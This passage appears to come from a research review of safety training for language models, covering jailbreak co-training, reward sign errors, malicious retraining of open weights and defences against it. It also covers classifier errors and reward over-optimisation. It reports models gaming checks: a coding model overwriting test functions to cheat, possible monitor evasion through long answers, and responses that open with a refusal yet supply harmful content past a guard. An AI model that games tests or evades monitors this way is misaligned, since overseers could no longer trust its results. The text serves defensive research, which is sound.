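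Yu and colleagues also show why a defender's success against the attacker it trains with is a poor measure of its safety. After 300 steps, *MAGIC*'s attacker succeeded only 14.3% of the time against four models it hadn't trained against, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. A defender would win nearly every round against such a weak attacker without learning much. *DACE*'s attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time against the same four models, but only 5.3% of the time against its own defender.

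### Games that are not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues object to the minus sign itself. Their method, AdvGame, asks the defender to give harmful requests a good deflection, meaning a safe response on a related subject. If the attacker's reward is simply the negative of the defender's, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is not a good deflection. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for what the defender should avoid: compliance with harmful requests and deflection of benign ones. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the attacker's rewards on a harmful request would be:

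| Response | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Good deflection | −1 | 0 |

The objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam and *MAGIC*, whose classifiers would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. With *MAGIC*'s weights, the defender would lose one point for answering a harmful request with gibberish and three for giving a harmful answer.

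AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons. A judge model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, y_w, over the other, y_l. Training then minimises

```
loss = − log σ( β · log( π(y_w)/ρ(y_w) ) − β · log( π(y_l)/ρ(y_l) ) )
```

where π is the model in training, ρ its reference model and σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser, measured against the reference. The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of rewritten prompts, and a rewrite that changes the original intent loses to any faithful one.

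On Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge, AdvGame cut attack success from 69.6% to 8.5% on WildJailbreak, from 36.3% to 10.3% on "Do Anything Now" prompts, and from 45.0% to 7.2% with PAIR. It did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, which searches for strings of characters that trigger compliance. GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately limited training to readable attacks. The side effects were worse on Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of benign prompts resembling jailbreaks that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. "Do Anything Now" prompts still succeeded 42.0% of the time on that model.

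Besides the change to the attacker's reward, two other design choices contributed to these gains. When the judge scored responses one at a time, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. AdvGame normally samples text from a running average of recent weights, which steadies training. Without this averaging, attack success rose to 49.5%.

*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) introduces WaltzRL, which trains two cooperating agents instead of an attacker and a defender. A feedback agent comments on a conversation agent's response, and the conversation agent incorporates any useful feedback while still answering only the user's original request. Neither agent writes attacks, so the prompts come from existing datasets, with 10,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The borderline prompts allow the method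 to train directly against over-refusal, but it doesn't search for new attacks.

### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

The real test of co-training is a comparison with an attacker that writes new prompts but no longer learns. Wen and colleagues ran one on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Benign jailbreak-shaped prompts answered | XSTest safe prompts answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
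|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker, no preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Learning attacker, prepared (*MAGIC*) | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

The full method has the highest attack success of the three trained versions. What it gains is usefulness, since it refuses fewer harmless requests and follows instructions better. This makes sense given that the attacker also earns points by disguising benign requests, which gives the defender practice at recognising them. Training with no attacker at all had the opposite effect. That defender answered 99.6% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 49.6% of the benign ones shaped like jailbreaks, so it had apparently learned to refuse anything that looked like an attack. (The paper gives its attack success on WildJailbreak as 12.7% in one place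 and 2.4% in another.)

Paulus and colleagues got a different result. When they trained the defender against a frozen attacker, 16.6% of WildJailbreak prompts succeeded, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. The defender's general abilities were about the same in both cases. But their frozen attacker had learned only the required format, while the one in *MAGIC* started with 20 strategies. Continuing to train the attacker may add little safety when it is already good.

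### Cost and what remains

Self-play in Self-RedTeam took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone, because the attacker has to write the extra prompts. When both versions also trained on conversation examples, self-play took 15% longer for Qwen2.5-7B and no longer for Llama-3.1-8B. A full run needed four high-end GPUs for two to four hours, or at most 16 GPU-hours. Methods that train separate attacker and defender models needed more computing. MAGIC used four GPUs for each role, and AdvGame used 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours, or as much as 768 GPU-hours. AdvGame's results are much better than Self-RedTeam's on most tests, but no one has compared the two with equal computing budgets.

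These costs are small compared with the cost of building a model, so a developer who already trains with reinforcement learning has good reason to add an attacker. It is less clear whether the attacker should keep learning. Continued learning keeps the attacks varied and can reduce over-refusal, but in *MAGIC*'s own test, training against a frozen attacker that could already use many strategies led to lower attack success.

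Multi-turn attacks are the clearest remaining failure. Even after *DACE*, X-Teaming succeeded on 79.1% of harmful requests when it could try ten strategies, and 37.5% of the individual strategies worked, down from 50.7%. *DACE* trains only on single prompts, and its grid doesn't include attacks that spread their purpose over several messages, so a better attacker within that grid still wouldn't train the defender against them.

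## Rewarding harmful output: accidents, tests and defences

In attacker–defender training, only the model that writes the prompts earns a reward when the other model's answer is harmful. Giving the answering model that reward too trains it to produce harmful output instead of avoiding it, which OpenAI once did by accident.

### The 2019 sign bug

Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to continue story excerpts in a positive, happy tone when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. Their full reward was the rating r minus the KL penalty, so reversing all of it gives

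```
−r(x, y) + β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )
```

The penalty has become a bonus for text that is improbable under the reference model, and gibberish is the most improbable text. The continuations were 24 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the log-probability of a random string under the reference model averages −260 or lower. With a β of 0.1, a policy that settled on one such string would typically receive a bonus of 26 or more. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1, so they would hardly affect the total reward.

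But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty itself. The two flips cancelled for that term, and training maximised

```
−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )
```

This objective still favours natural language and reverses only the rating. The researchers had instructed labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, so the reward model gave it very low ratings. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting labellers stop a run that had gone wrong, much as any worker in Toyota's factories can halt the line by pulling a cord.

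### What a reversed reward does to training

Under GRPO, replacing every reward r with −r also reverses the group's mean and leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so

```
new A_i = ( −r_i + mean ) / std = −A_i
```

In the earlier group with two safe responses in eight, flipping the reward's sign changes the advantage from +1.73 to −1.73 for safe responses and from −0.58 to +0.58 for unsafe ones. GRPO usually keeps the KL penalty outside the reward, so a sign error in the reward would leave the penalty working correctly. A single mistake could therefore produce the kind of fluent failure that took two sign flips in 2019.

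The exp(reward/β) formula gives the result of ideal training. With β at 0.5, a reversed 0-or-1 reward multiplies the weight of harmful answers by e², about 7.4. If the model originally gives a harmful answer to a prompt 10% of the time, the harmful weight grows from 0.10 to 0.74 while the safe weight stays at 0.90, so the harmful share rises to about 45%. With β at 0.1, it would rise to 99.96%.

A reversed run can also exactly cancel a safety run. Safety training with the same β takes this prompt from 10% to 1.5%. If a reversed run then uses the safety-trained model as its reference, the odds of harm grow by the same factor by which they shrank, and the harmful share returns to 10%. In practice, training has to sample a harmful answer before it can reinforce one, so a model that almost always refuses is harder to corrupt than the formula predicts.

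### Whether penalised examples can teach what they penalise

Even when the reward has the correct sign, a penalised example exposes the model to the text it is supposed to avoid. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model can later generate that text. He used random passwords, which a model can learn only by memorising them.

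Roger trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, to avoid 2,560 passwords after the word "regular". He then trained it to write 95% of them after the word "reverse", and measured how probable the other 5% became after the same word. Training had never encouraged the model to write those. Each password had 16 tokens drawn from a set of 26, so random guessing would pick the right token 3.8% of the time. The trained model gave the right token a probability of about 4.3%, a relative increase of 13%. This makes a whole password about seven times as likely as it would be by chance, but its probability is still only about one in 6 × 10²¹.

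The effect appeared consistently over eight runs, although Roger measured it at the most favourable moment of each run. It appeared only when the two cue words differed, half of the network stayed frozen while the model learned to avoid the passwords, and the model practised writing more than three quarters of the passwords. Some other Pythia models did not show it. Roger trained the model on comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning, though he expects long reinforcement learning runs to give the same result.

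Ordinary safety training is less concerning because GRPO penalises responses that the policy model sampled itself, so it could already write them. Roger similarly argues that jailbreaks mostly recover abilities the model had before its safety training. The risk is greater for secrets that come from outside the model, such as a leaked password or an unpatched security flaw. Developers can avoid this risk by keeping such secrets out of the training data.

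### Why developers test their own models

Deliberately training a model with a reversed reward can remove its refusals. A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore learns little from testing refusals alone. Other people can change the model afterwards, and the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous risk assessment should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

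Besides removing refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. On one biology test, the released version scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall, it scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below its "High" risk threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that threshold in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

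The study also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain those models, so it probably underestimated what they could do if an attacker retrained them. The "worst case" also assumes the training methods of 2025. The weights will remain available as those methods improve, so later attackers may get more out of them.

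### Training a model to give the same short refusal

Once the weights are public, any defence has to be built into them. An obvious starting point is GRPO's dependence on differences in reward within a group of answers. If a model answers harmfully once in 10,000 samples, fewer than one in 1,000 groups of eight contain a harmful answer to reinforce. This dependence, which hampers safety training on the hardest prompts, can therefore protect a model that is already safe.

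*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes a defence called Reward Neutralization. Before release, the developer uses GRPO to reward brief refusals that contain as little information as possible. Explanations and technical details reduce the reward, even in a refusal. An attacker's reward function should then give every response about the same low score, so the attacker's training has little difference in reward to learn from.

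Cao trained the defence separately for biochemical hazards and cybercrime, with 60 to 80 prompts for each, and then ran 200 steps of hostile reinforcement learning. A grading model scored the responses from 0 to 10 for harm:

| Model | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | Defended, before | Defended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
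| Ministral-8B | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The difference is large, but the test used only 20 new prompts in each of the two fields. The defended Qwen model was also still getting worse, going from 0.1 at step 50 to 1.5 at step 100 and 2.0 at step 200.

The printed examples raise doubts about what the scores measure. After 185 steps, a defended model answered a question about making a toxic gas with "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved." This is harmless, but it is a broken sentence rather than a refusal. The undefended model's answer was repetitive nonsense, so high scores may not always mean usable instructions.

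Cao reports no tests of ordinary ability or over-refusal. The defence also conflicts with rewards that favour explained refusals, such as OpenAI's safe-completions, and it would have to cover every category of harm. Kabir and Tiganj (2026) found in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance* that reinforcement learning on one category of harmful request made models comply across nearly all of the 16 categories they tested.

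### Removing the randomness

*Token Buncher* describes a defence that targets randomness directly. The entropy of the next token measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities:

```
H = − Σ p · log p
```

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.06. The paper proves that the size of a reinforcement learning update is at most a constant times √H, where H is the entropy, whatever the reward. Entropy therefore has to shrink a hundredfold for this limit to shrink tenfold.

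The defender again uses GRPO. On harmful prompts, the reward is the negative of the response's average entropy, so the model learns to give nearly the same answer every time. On benign prompts, the reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model. With a simpler version that minimised entropy directly, without reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave harmful responses to 40.5% of HarmBench's requests after hostile training, compared with 45.0% without a defence. The model's low entropy had not carried over to all of the attacker's prompts.

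Low entropy has another weakness, which is that a compliant answer can become likely once an attacker suppresses the refusal. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99% and the first token of a compliant answer has 0.6%. If the refusal token is suppressed, the compliant token has 60% of the remaining probability. The defence therefore adds noise by training the model to spread the last 1% at random over all other tokens. With 50,000 of them, each would have about 0.002% of the remaining probability. Hostile training should then amplify random tokens and produce gibberish. The defence alternates between training for lower entropy and adding noise.

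The tests covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four reinforcement learning algorithms. Without a defence, the models responded harmfully after hostile training to 43–57% of HarmBench's requests and 68–86% of those in StrongREJECT, another collection of harmful requests. With the defence, the rate never exceeded 2% on either. With four earlier defences, designed mainly against supervised training, the rate on HarmBench was 27–65%.

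The side effects were small. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge stayed within three points of their original values, and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models answered fell by 2 to 3 percentage points. The defended 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could still learn harmless new tasks, and the protection remained after that training.

The defence was weaker against harmful requests unlike those the defender had used. When the attacker trained on requests wrapped in role-play and invented scenarios, about 14% of responses to the test requests were harmful. Adding a tenth of that data to the defence brought the rate back to 0.5% or less, but a defender has to know about such data in advance. The defence also does not reliably stop supervised training, which can restore some harmful behaviour but weakens the model's abilities. The paper recommends combining it with a defence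 built to stop supervised training. It did not test Reward Neutralization, so there is no direct comparison of the two.

### Probing the customer's reward

Some companies keep the weights and sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies prompts and scores the responses, while the provider samples the responses and updates the model. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a customer can misuse this arrangement. On one commercial service, training with a harmful reward raised gpt-oss-20b's average harm score from 1.9 to 66.6.

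Their defence tests the customer's reward function without seeing its code. The provider secretly replaces some of the responses in a group with bait, which comes from a model that it has trained to answer harmful requests. When the scores come back, it computes

```
gap = average reward of the bait − average reward of the other responses
```

If the gap is zero or positive, the provider flips the sign of every reward in the group, the same change that caused the 2019 accident. Suppose 6 of 24 responses are bait and average 8 points, while the model's own 18 responses average 1. The gap is 7, so the provider reverses the rewards, and training discourages the harmful answers that the customer tried to encourage. The update does not use the bait responses.

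Huang and colleagues mixed 20% harmful prompts into three harmless tasks. The harm score runs higher for worse responses, and the ranges show the variation between runs:

| Harmless task | Harm score, no defence | Harm score, with bait | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, with bait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPoints | 28.6 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 91.9% | 95.7% |
| AlfWorld | 59.4 | 14.5 ± 11.5 | 50.1% | 49.1% |
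| WebShop | 61.1 | 22.0 ± 14.0 | 62.0% | 61.1% |

On EZPoints, the defended model ended up about as safe as before training, when it scored 6.75. On the other two tasks, the protection was weaker and varied greatly between runs. Qwen3-8B both supplied the attacker's reward and judged the results, so flipping the reward trained the defended model to score well with its own judge.

The defence missed fewer than 10% of the groups with a harmful reward. Its false alarm rate on the harmless task was about 75% at the start, but most false alarms did no damage. At first the model fails every attempt, so all its rewards are 0 and flipping their sign changes nothing. Once the model starts to succeed, its rewards exceed those of the bait and the false alarms decline. However, the harmless tasks all had exact right answers. A vaguer reward, such as a score for writing style, might be higher for the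 bait by chance, and the provider would then train the model against its customer's wishes.

Huang and colleagues also prove a limit on missed detections:

```
miss rate ≤ 2 · exp( − min(b, G − b) · D² / (2C²) )
```

Here b is the number of bait responses in a group of G, D is the expected gap and C is the highest possible reward. With 6 baits in 24, a gap of 7 and rewards up to 10, the formula guarantees only that the defence's miss rate is at most 46%. The miss rate measured in experiments is much lower, but it is not guaranteed to hold against new attacks.

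The only informed attack tested tries to recognise the bait and give it low scores. It raised the miss rate to about 30% but made the model no more harmful, because the attacker also gave low scores to harmful answers from the model it was trying to corrupt. But with a single bait response per group, the harm score rose from 6.1 to 13.7. The defence added 4% to training time and 47% to GPU memory. It also requires the provider to build and guard a harmful model, and it can't protect weights that anyone can download.

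### Which altered models can be repaired

Kabir and Tiganj compared three ways of altering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: reinforcement learning with a harmful reward, supervised training on harmful answers, and direct removal of a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing. All three produced models that scored above 4.5 out of 5 for harm on direct requests, but the models differed in other ways:

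| Measure | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen | 71.3% | 69.4% | 9.1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama | 84.6% | 81.5% | 0.7% |
| Harm score after a safety reminder | Qwen | – | 1.53 | 4.29 |
| Harm score after a safety reminder | Llama | – | 2.56 | 4.78 |

The models altered by reinforcement learning still recognised harmful requests about as well as the originals and could judge that a safe assistant should refuse, but they complied anyway. A short instruction to consider whether a request was unsafe restored much of the refusal. After supervised training, the models had largely lost the ability to recognise harmful requests, and the same instruction had almost no effect.

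The damage from supervised training depends on how strong the training is. Gentler supervised runs in *Token Buncher* lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the same mathematics test by less than two points, but they also left the model less harmful than reinforcement learning did.

Kabir and Tiganj tried to repair each altered model by putting back the original model's refusal direction. This worked well when they had removed only that direction, worked partly after reinforcement learning, and did nothing after supervised training. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly changes how the model responds to what it detects, while supervised training in this experiment disrupted much more of the network.

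An attacker who holds the weights can leave out the repair and the reminder. Both measures are more useful to a company hosting a model whose safety was damaged by a customer or by mistake. The company can also go back to an earlier copy of the weights.

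## What happens when the classifier is wrong

A classifier's error rate on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of what a policy model will learn from it, because training changes the responses the classifier scores. When the policy model samples a harmful response that the classifier mistakenly passes, the next update makes similar responses more common, so the model can learn to exploit the classifier's weaknesses without any prior information about them.

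### What remains after filtering

Suppose a classifier raises no false alarms and catches 95% of harmful responses, and training removes exactly what it catches:

| Responses | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 95.2% |
| Harmful and caught | 47.5% | 0% |
| Harmful and missed | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Safe according to the classifier | 52.5% | 100% |

The policy model is much safer, since true harm has fallen from 50% to 4.8%. But missed harm has nearly doubled, and the classifier catches none of the remaining harm. Ideal training with a light KL penalty gives the same result. Safe responses and missed harmful ones both earn a reward of 1, so their shares grow by the same factor and their ratio stays at 20 to 1.

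The 4.8% figure assumes that every prompt gets the same mix of safe and harmful answers. Suppose instead that the model always answers half of the prompts safely and the other half harmfully, and that the classifier misses 5% of the harmful answers. The totals before training are the same. But on the second half of the prompts, only the harmful answers that the classifier misses earn a reward, so they are all that remain once training removes the caught ones. The classifier again scores 100% of responses as safe, while half of them are harmful. In practice, safe behavior from the first half would spread to the second, but jailbreak prompts on which a model almost never samples a safe response come close to this case.

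Missed harm also grows beyond 4.8% of responses if it receives a higher reward than safe text. A reward that includes helpfulness can cause this, because a harmful answer that passes the classifier may satisfy the request better than a careful one. If its reward were one point higher, missed harm would grow to 27% of responses at a β of 0.5 and to 99.9% at a β of 0.1. A writing style that gets past the classifier on one prompt may also do so on many others, in which case the shared weights would spread it across prompts during training, just as they spread refusals.

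### What each error teaches

The policy model learns to write more of the harmful text that the classifier misses, and to avoid good answers that the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. A third error occurs when the classifier scores a refusal as safe whatever the prompt. The label is correct, since a refusal does no harm, but the reward is wrong if the request deserved an answer.

The first two errors have very different effects in arithmetic, where researchers know the correct answers and can introduce errors deliberately. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and took longer to become about as accurate as with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong answers, the counterpart of missing harm, did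 lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50, and learning stalled. When it accepted anything containing the word "python", the models began to write code with invented output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker's error rate before training did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

False alarms are probably worse in safety training, where a model can avoid them by refusing instead of finding another way to give a good answer.

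Random errors do much less harm than errors that a model can learn to trigger. *Rate or Fate?*, a theoretical paper, derives a simple condition for them. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) defines

```
J = (share of good responses rewarded) − (share of bad responses rewarded)
```

Training still converges on good responses when J is above zero, though more slowly, and converges on bad ones when J is below zero. HaloGuard 2.0 has a 14.3% false alarm rate and a 19.5% miss rate, which give it a J of 0.66. Experiments on programming tasks in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) fit the theory. Raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each setting had a single run.

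However, a positive J is only limited reassurance, because a guard model's errors are not random. The errors also change as the policy model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that one verifier's rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

The third error appeared early in Anthropic's work, when Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. Because the crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful reply, the data showed what to avoid but gave no examples of excellent answers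 to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means raising the training score so far that the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or declines. In April 2022, Bai and colleagues tested for it by splitting their comparison data in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a policy on the first model's scores and tracked the second model's scores as well. The two models' scores agreed at first, but later the second model's were lower. Larger preference models were more robust.

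They also found that the training score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For small changes to a policy, the reward grows in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence grows with its square, so quadrupling the divergence doubles the gain in reward. This relation describes the training score, and people's ratings of the model did not improve as much.

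Six months later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the two come apart. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its score was the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its verdicts and then optimised a policy against the smaller ones. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

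```
gold score = d · (α − β · log d),   where d = √KL
```

α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. By this formula, it returns to its starting value when d is e times as large as at the peak, which corresponds to a KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. The training score keeps rising long after the gold score peaks.

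Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy model five times as large did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

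Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows as

```
√( min( log M, K ) )
```

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Optimising beyond a K of about log M therefore gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. Because of the logarithm, data helps very slowly. Doubling the safe divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million, for example. The predicted dependence on M fitted experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely. Those experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of running reinforcement learning, and a 70-billion-parameter model again stood in for people.

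With language models as judges, the true score may never rise at all. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train small models on school mathematics, with a judge that saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are three of the judges used with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy model, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy after |
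|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% |

Better judges limited the damage but did not prevent it. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47% of wrong answers late in training, up from 16% at the start. Wang used no KL penalty. Rewarding answers that were actually correct didn't detectably improve this small policy model either, so judge errors explain the decline under the weaker judges but not the lack of progress. For a larger policy model, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while judge rewards brought no detectable gain.

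### Cases in and near safety training

In the closest real test of the worked example, Lee, Moon and colleagues (*Jev-as-a-Reward*, November 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the scores of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability of harm. They used Qwen3Guard, which supplied none of the reward in these runs, to find harmful responses that Jev judged harmless with at least 93% confidence.

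When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, the harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, significantly in seven. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Filtering alone would have increased this rate slightly, so training evidently also taught the model to avoid some harm that Jev could not detect. The harm that Jev caught usually fell faster, so missed harm made up a growing share of what remained.

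A 0-or-1 reward from the same classifier had the opposite effect, raising missed harm by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. HarmBench attack success still fell, from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the problem. The cause is uncertain, but it may be that too many groups of responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards and so provided no training signal: 92%, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. GRPO can magnify meaningless differences between probabilities, but for this classifier the probability reward evidently still worked better than the 0-or-1 reward.

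Lee and colleagues also used WildGuard's probabilities as the reward. Missed harm stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard's labels, but it rose in both runs according to a second judge, gpt-oss-120b. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses "Unsafe".

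*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes how an attacker can also exploit its scorer. When Qwen3Guard's label is the only reward, the attacker can earn high scores for replies that have drifted away from the harmful request it was given. The method therefore gives no reward unless the attack stays close in meaning to that request.

In April 2026, *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues) reported reward hacking in a guard model, GuardAdvisor, which was being trained to label prompts as harmful or harmless and explain why. The first reward counted keywords shared with a reference answer, and the score rose to nearly 1 within six training steps. This reward detected the label but not contradictions between the label and the explanation. One high-scoring output called a request harmless, then explained that it was harmful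 because it asked for venues that ignore age checks for alcohol.

The fix was a language-model judge that gives a reward of 1 only if the output has exactly one valid label, the label is correct, and the explanation agrees with both the label and the reference. The judge's reward rose more slowly, as expected from a stricter test. But the comparison covers only those first six steps, so it does not show how accurate a model fully trained on each reward would have been.

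Programming gives a clearer view of what an imperfect monitor can do. Researchers gave Qwen3-4B coding problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that ran the tests, and it learned to cheat on 79% of test problems. They then added monitors that flagged cheating, and either penalised the flagged answers or dropped them from training. A perfect monitor used as a penalty kept cheating near zero. With a 90% accurate one, cheating took hold in one run of three, and the arithmetic explains why. A flagged cheat earned 0.5 and an unflagged one 3.5, for an average of

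```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
```

An honest wrong answer received a reward of only 0.5, so cheating had a higher expected reward even though the monitor usually caught it. A larger penalty would have fixed this, but it would also have penalized falsely flagged answers more heavily.

The same calculation applies to the Qwen team's hybrid reward. If harmful answers that the guard misses have a helpfulness score of 2, harmful answers get a higher average reward than refusals once the guard misses more than 42% of them. Typical miss rates are lower, but the rate for a particular style of answer might be higher.

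The coding models may also have learned to evade the monitors. In one run that dropped flagged answers, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, and the language-model judge was much less accurate on long responses. There were too few runs to be sure that the model had adapted to the judge. Penalizing flagged answers worked better than dropping them.

### Remedies

The easiest precaution is to evaluate with a judge that supplied no reward. This can reveal over-optimisation, as Bai and colleagues' second preference model did, but it does not prevent it. It has changed conclusions about Qwen3-4B's hybrid reward and about Self-RedTeam. Its weakness is that different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev confidently passed 30, and Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about three misses.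 Using larger models does not easily fix this, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of ten confident misses that people had labelled harmful.

Combining several classifiers in the reward also helps less when they make the same mistakes. Requiring a response to pass both Jev and Llama Guard 3 would halve Jev's confident misses, but it would cut them by about nine tenths if the two classifiers' errors were independent. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a benefit from combining ordinary reward models, but the evidence in safety training is less encouraging. Lee and colleagues sent the responses on which Jev was unsure to GPT-4o mini. In a human-labelled sample, GPT-4o mini caught seven of nine harmful responses but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. On Llama, attack success did not clearly fall, and refusals of harmless but alarming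 prompts rose from 26% to 50% in one run and from 16% to 39% in the other.

Human checks don't depend on another classifier, and a small sample is enough to catch large failures. In the worked example, 4.8% of passed responses are harmful, so a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one harmful response. If only 0.5% were harmful, the chance would be 39%, so it makes sense to concentrate human checks on responses where two judges disagree.

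Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from two of the probability-reward runs on Llama. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as harmful, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the missed harm seven- to ninefold. The annotators often disagreed, and they never both called one of these confidently passed responses harmful, so some of what Jev missed is text that people also find borderline. The audit did not cover the two runs with a 0-or-1 reward. Missed harm rose in both according to Qwen3Guard's and gpt-oss-120b's labels, but no human labels confirm the increase.

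Retraining the classifier on the policy's own output addresses the cause of the errors, because it adds labels for the kind of text that training has made common. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks, using new crowdworker comparisons. In a controlled test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with a preference model that had learned partly from newer policies' responses. But that test covered only helpfulness, and the comparisons collected from the newer policies included no red-teaming.

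Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β · d · log k to the gold score. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. It also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last. But Bai and colleagues' preference model was right on 74% of comparisons between early responses and only 67% of those between the newest ones.

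A related approach trains a detector for exploitation instead of correcting the classifier. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first train a "hacker" model to find weaknesses in a fixed reward model, while an auditor learns to recognise the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activity. When the policy model is then trained, the auditor lowers the reward for responses that look exploitative. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped against others, which is useful because developers can't predict every error that a policy model will find.

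## How much attack success falls, by kind of attack

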